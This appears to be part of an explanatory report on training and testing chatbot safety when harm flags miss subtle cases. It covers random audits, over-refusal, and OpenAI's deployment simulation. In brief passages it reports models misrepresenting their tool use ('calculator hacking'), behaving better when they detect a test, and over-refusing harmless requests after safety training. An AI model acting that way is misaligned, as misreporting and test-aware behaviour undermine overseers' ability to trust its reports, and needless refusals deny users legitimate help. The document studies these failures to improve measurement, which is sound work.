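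The method had a median AUC of 0.620 on data from 5,301 hospital patients with some of the sepsis labels hidden, compared with 0.593 for the next-best method and 0.633 for a model that had every label. In the earlier simulation, it scored 0.787, below the 0.815 from leaving out untested patients. But its worst result was 0.768, much better than the worst result of 0.623 from leaving those patients out.

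The pseudo-labelling method assumes that the recorded features explain who has the condition and that unlabelled cases had some chance of being labelled. A fixed flagging threshold breaks the second assumption. If the first model gives a subtly harmful conversation a probability of 0.01 and such conversations are never reviewed, retraining provides no evidence to correct that figure. Pseudo-labels are therefore more plausible as an addition to a random audit than as a replacement.

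**Differences between reviewers.** Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, note that a loan applicant rejected by one bank officer might have got a loan from another, and therefore a repayment record. If applicants reach officers more or less at random, comparing the officers' records narrows the range of possible repayment rates.

Suppose two employees screen the same mix of conversations and send some for full review. Of the conversations the first employee screens, 25% turn out harmful, 25% turn out harmless and half get no full review, so the harm rate is between 25% and 75%. For the second employee, 15% turn out harmful and 45% harmless, which gives a range of 15% to 55%. Because the mix is the same, the true rate must fall within both ranges, so it is between 25% and 55%.

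Chen, Li and Mao took 10,459 home-loan records with known repayment outcomes, assigned them at random to ten simulated officers and hid the outcomes of the applicants the officers rejected. The officers also used information that wasn't available to the model. Classifiers trained with ranges like these predicted repayment more accurately than classifiers trained only on the labelled applicants, and the advantage grew as the officers' extra information became more influential. Weighting the labelled applicants by their recorded features helped little.

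Assigning conversations to reviewers at random doesn't help if a classifier has already selected the queue. A developer could instead vary the classifier's threshold across randomly chosen parts of the traffic, which would give conversations that score between the thresholds some chance of review. But a random audit is simpler and also reaches conversations that score below the lowest threshold.

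### Training without flagged conversations

Missed harms might not need their own examples if training on overt harm also reduces subtle harm. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that safety training can carry over to new tests (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They had AI agents devise ways to train small models to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. The agents improved each method against three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, models trained with the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a separate experiment, about 2,400 training examples brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the same failures.

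But methods that the agents improved against only one benchmark did not generalise. A queue in which 95% of the corrections concern overt harm may be as narrow as a single benchmark. All ten failures were also known well enough to have benchmarks, whereas a harm that nobody has noticed has none.

Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse overtly harmful requests, two questions seeking the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording but answered the other in full, so its safety training failed to carry over from one wording to the other. Safe-completion training, which judges the answer against written policies instead of judging the user's apparent intent, made responses to such ambiguous requests safer in the matched comparison. The test used about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts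 selected for their relevance to safety, more than half of them about illegal activity, so the result may not apply to a chat about friends that nobody had associated with safety.

Training from a written policy doesn't require flags, but the policy has to cover the harm and the training prompts have to involve it. Red teamers and prompt-writing models can supply such prompts for any harm they can identify. These prompts are better than an audit for severe but extremely rare harms, such as help with a biological weapon, which a random sample would almost never include. An audit is better for ordinary-looking harms that nobody thought to write a prompt about, so a developer has reason to use both.

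No published study appears to have compared a chatbot trained only on flagged conversations with one also trained on examples found through audits. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) comes closest, filling gaps in a public safety dataset. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of *features*, each with a written description. They looked for safety-related features that the existing examples activated weakly or not at all, generated prompts from the descriptions, and kept those that activated the intended feature. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different sets of 8,000 safety examples.

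| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8,000 from the dataset | 22.0% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 from the dataset, 4,000 general synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| 4,000 from the dataset, 4,000 aimed at gaps | 24.0% | 20.5% |

Filling the gaps raised overall accuracy from 71.75% to 77.75%, but only because the model refused fewer harmless requests, and it also answered slightly more harmful ones. This supports choosing examples carefully, but it doesn't show that training on audit findings would reduce missed harm.

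### Avoiding new refusals

Corrections for subtle harm can make a chatbot too cautious because the harmful conversations look much like ordinary ones. Suppose 100 harmful conversations and 20,000 harmless ones each week involve trouble with friends. If training on the corrections fixes all 100 but makes the chatbot refuse or lecture the user in 5% of the harmless ones, it produces 1,000 worse answers a week, or ten for each harmful conversation it fixes.

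The model in *Qwen-Scope* refused 3.5% of harmless requests before it had any safety examples and 34.5% after 8,000 examples from the public dataset, even though the researchers had balanced harmful and harmless examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples brought smaller and smaller safety gains while refusals of harmless requests rose. A small set chosen for its behaviour and range of categories worked better.

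Each new harmful example needs at least one closely similar harmless example. If the chatbot in the harmful conversation urges a user to drop friends who forgot a birthday, the harmless one could involve a user who wants to end a friendship with someone who keeps stealing from them. The chatbot should question dropping friends over a birthday, but it can support ending the friendship with the thief. Some matches will already be among the 240 harmless conversations the search found, and writers can create others by changing the detail that makes the advice harmful.

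The corrected response should also be useful. For subtle harm it is seldom a refusal, since a user like the one in the birthday example needs a reply that takes the hurt seriously and suggests talking to the friends. Under Yuan and colleagues' reward, a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while an equally safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.8 gets 0.8.

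Matching fails if the training input leaves out the detail that separates the two cases. In the earlier fasting example, only a disclosure in another conversation separates the 20 harmful cases from the 180 harmless ones. Without that disclosure in the input, the developer would train the model to give opposite answers to the same text. The input for the 20 must note the disclosure, and the chatbot needs the same information when it talks to users.

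## Testing whether the safety training worked

After fine-tuning, the developer needs to know how much harm the new chatbot still does. Flagged conversations are the easiest test material to find because reviewers have already labelled them. But a test set built from them can overstate the improvement, because it has the same gaps as training data built from flags.

### How a flagged test set overstates success

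Suppose training in the invented example removes 90% of overt harm and 10% of subtle harm. The developer tests the new chatbot on 950 harmful flagged conversations from a week held out of training. The chatbot still answers badly in 90 of the 900 overt cases and 45 of the 50 subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures on the flagged test set | 950 | 135 | 86% |
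| Confirmed harmful flags per week | 950 | 135 | 86% |
| Missed harms per week | 1,050 | 865 | 18% |
| All harmful conversations per week | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

The weekly count of confirmed flags doesn't confirm the test set's 86%, because the same flaggers picked the cases for both. The two figures match exactly, which could easily persuade a manager that the 86% is right, but actual harm has fallen by only half.

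The size of the error follows a simple rule. Let $R_k$ be the flaggers' recall for harm of type $k$, $a_k$ the share of that harm that training removes, and $R$ the overall recall. Then

$$\text{fall on the test set} - \text{actual fall} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_k, a_k)}{R},$$

where the covariance runs over all harmful conversations before training. In the example it is 0.17, and dividing by 0.475 gives the gap of 36 percentage points. There would be no gap if training worked equally well on every type of harm, or if the flaggers caught every type equally well. Training on flagged cases tends to produce a gap, because the types with the most flags also get the most corrections.

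The test set has a second bias because it contains only conversations where the old chatbot failed. Suppose a new chatbot does just as much harm as the old one, but half of its failures happen in conversations that the old one handled well. It would fail on only half of the test set, and harm would seem to have halved. Chance adds to this effect, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and even the old one would answer some of these conversations well on a second try. The developer can remove the effect of chance by running the old chatbot on the set again instead of assuming that it fails every time, but the set still won't include the new chatbot's new failures.

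OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the company's current flagship model, partly addresses this by testing factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counts how often the new model repeats the flagged error and how often it makes any error. The second count includes cases where the model corrects the flagged error but makes a different one. The test does not cover conversations that no user flagged.

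### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can avoid both biases by testing on conversations chosen without regard to how the old chatbot performed. Williams and colleagues studied a way to do this before release, which they call *deployment simulation*. They choose user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, delete everything after each chosen message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. Model judges based on GPT-5 Thinking grade the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using tools. The share of bad replies forecasts how often the candidate will misbehave after release. Once the model is in use, the same judges grade its real replies to check the forecast.

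The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The team made the other forecasts in retrospect.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which is close to a flagged test set because it consists of real prompts that had earlier led OpenAI's models to misbehave. They used both to predict whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common from one model to the next. In 13 cases the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

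Challenging Prompts and the simulation can give opposite results. For help with violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, which suggested that the newer model was worse. But the simulation forecast a fall from 26 to 14 bad replies per 100,000, and the rate in real traffic fell from 35 to 20.

The result depends on few cases, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13. Three of those five concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts, so the test could not show a change. Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

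The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Tests built from older models' failures would not have targeted this behaviour. An automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release, though this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

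All of this evidence is about measurement. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how finished models behave. They did not compare models trained on different data, so their results can't show whether training on flagged conversations leaves in place the harms that flagging missed.

### Where the simulation falls short

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the 9 where rates changed less, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

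OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, but some errors were much larger. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on the model's own traffic and compared the results with its real replies. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

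OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A harmful failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The check after release can also miss a kind of harm, because the same judges grade both the simulated and the real replies. If they don't recognise that harm, they will overlook it in both sets, and the forecast will look accurate.

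The simulation replaces only one reply. If the old model has spent 40 exchanges confirming a user's suspicions, the candidate model takes over only after those exchanges. It may respond well to the last message, but the test can't show whether it would have let the conversation get that far. Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. It may help more with harms that build up slowly.

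Models rarely classify real conversations as tests, which is an advantage because a model may behave better when it detects a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional tests. A test set of flagged conversations probably shares much of this advantage, because those conversations are also real.

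Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test using public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. On average, their estimates of how often three GPT-5 models misbehaved were within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. People who knew their chats would become public may also have avoided sensitive subjects, so WildChat could be weakest for measuring the subtle harms that flaggers miss.

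### Reading OpenAI's October 2025 figures

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The announcement contains three sets of results, which measure different things.

| Fall in undesired responses | Production traffic | Hard test, automated grading | Hard conversations, clinicians' ratings |
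|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The headline figure comes from the first column, the only one that describes ordinary use. The second column is calculated from the share of test responses that met OpenAI's standards. On the mental health test, for example, that share rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, so this doesn't mean that users encountered 89% fewer bad responses. The clinicians' ratings also come from selected cases, and they compare the new model with the older GPT-4o instead of the previous version of GPT-5.

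Even the production figures depend on detection. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, and it doesn't publish the recall of its detection system. Let $R$ be the share of undesired responses that the system could detect before the update, $a$ the fall among those, and $b$ the fall among the rest. The actual fall is then

$$R\,a + (1-R)\,b.$$

If the system detected half of the undesired responses, a measured fall of 65% would mean an actual fall of 32.5% if the undetected half didn't improve at all, and 65% if it improved equally. Likewise, a measured fall of 80% would mean an actual fall of between 40% and 80%. If the system detected only 20% of the undesired responses, the lower figures would be 13% and 16%. The update may well have worked equally well on the undetected responses, but the published figures don't measure that.

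False alarms can cause the opposite error, making the training look less effective than it was. If the number of false alarms stays steady while unsafe replies become less common, the total count falls by a smaller percentage than the number of unsafe replies, as happened with the model judge's count in the audit.

OpenAI's figures measure the fall in responses that "do not fully comply" with its guidelines, which may include minor lapses as well as dangerous ones. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to additional safeguards as well as the improved model, so it can't all be credited to training. The announcement also gives no absolute failure rates for production traffic. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but readers can't convert the 65% reduction into a number of people without knowing how often ChatGPT answered those messages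 badly before and after.

### What hard tests do better

A random sample is a poor way to detect a small improvement. Suppose a change to the training data reduces harm by a tenth, from 0.2% to 0.18% of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need to label about 740,000 random conversations before the change and as many after it. On a hard test where failures fall from 50% to 45%, about 1,600 cases for each version would be enough. Random samples are therefore too slow for someone comparing ten versions of a training set in a week.

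Hard tests can also include conversations that escalate slowly, and severe harms that a random sample would almost never contain, such as help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's answers over a conversation and a judge grades every reply. On self-harm, 93.7% of GPT-5.5's replies were judged acceptable, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4.

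A score on a hard test doesn't measure how often the harm occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results from both hard prompts and a simulation of ordinary traffic. On hard prompts about sexual content, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored practically the same, at 0.944 and 0.948. From the simulation, OpenAI forecast that violations in ordinary traffic would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged the absolute rate low enough to release the model. It also used a lenient significance test, under which about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

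The developer can combine the two by using hard tests to measure the improvement for each type of harm, and the random audit to measure how common each type is. In the invented example, the flagged test set correctly shows a 90% fall for overt harm and 10% for subtle harm. Only the mix is wrong. If an audit shows that the two were equally common before training, the overall fall is

$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 50\%.$$

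This works only if the test cases are typical of their type, and the 50 flagged cases of subtle harm may not be. Adding cases found in audits makes the hard test more representative, provided the developer hasn't trained on them.

### A checklist for judging the result

1. Keep a random sample that never enters training. Choose it by account, so that two conversations from the same user don't end up on opposite sides, and do so before anyone searches for similar cases or writes variants. Exclude it from the pool of safe examples as well. Hard tests need the same protection. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after training had finished, and in its fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had not produced any training data.

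2. Make the same measurement before and after. Run the old and new chatbots on the same conversations, with the same judge and the same version of the policy. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, and then found that the judge had penalised translations that its policy allows. Without that check, the drop would have looked like a failure of training. Later changes to the simulation also prevented OpenAI from checking the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, so a developer should keep a working copy of the old method.

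3. Report results by type of harm, with the number of cases. In October 2025, the hard-test score for mental health in OpenAI's addendum rose from 0.273 to 0.926, while the score for extremism slipped from 0.933 to 0.925. The second change may be noise, but an average over all categories would hide even a serious decline. A type with only five test cases needs more cases before anyone claims progress on it.

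4. Put an interval on missed harm. Suppose reviewers in the invented example read 3,000 unflagged conversations before training and 3,000 after, using the most efficient split between the judge's top group and the rest. The 95% interval for the fall in total harm would be so wide that it included no fall at all. With 39,000 on each side, it would run from about 35% to 65%, enough to rule out the 86% from the flagged test set. Few teams can read that many, so most will have to publish a wide interval.

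5. Measure over-refusal alongside harm. A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The random sample is well suited to this, because nearly all of it is harmless. If needless refusals rise from 1% to 2% of conversations, 3,000 random ones would contain about 60 instead of 30, which is a clear difference even though the same sample contains only about six harmful conversations before training. Add a set of harmless requests that resemble the corrected ones.
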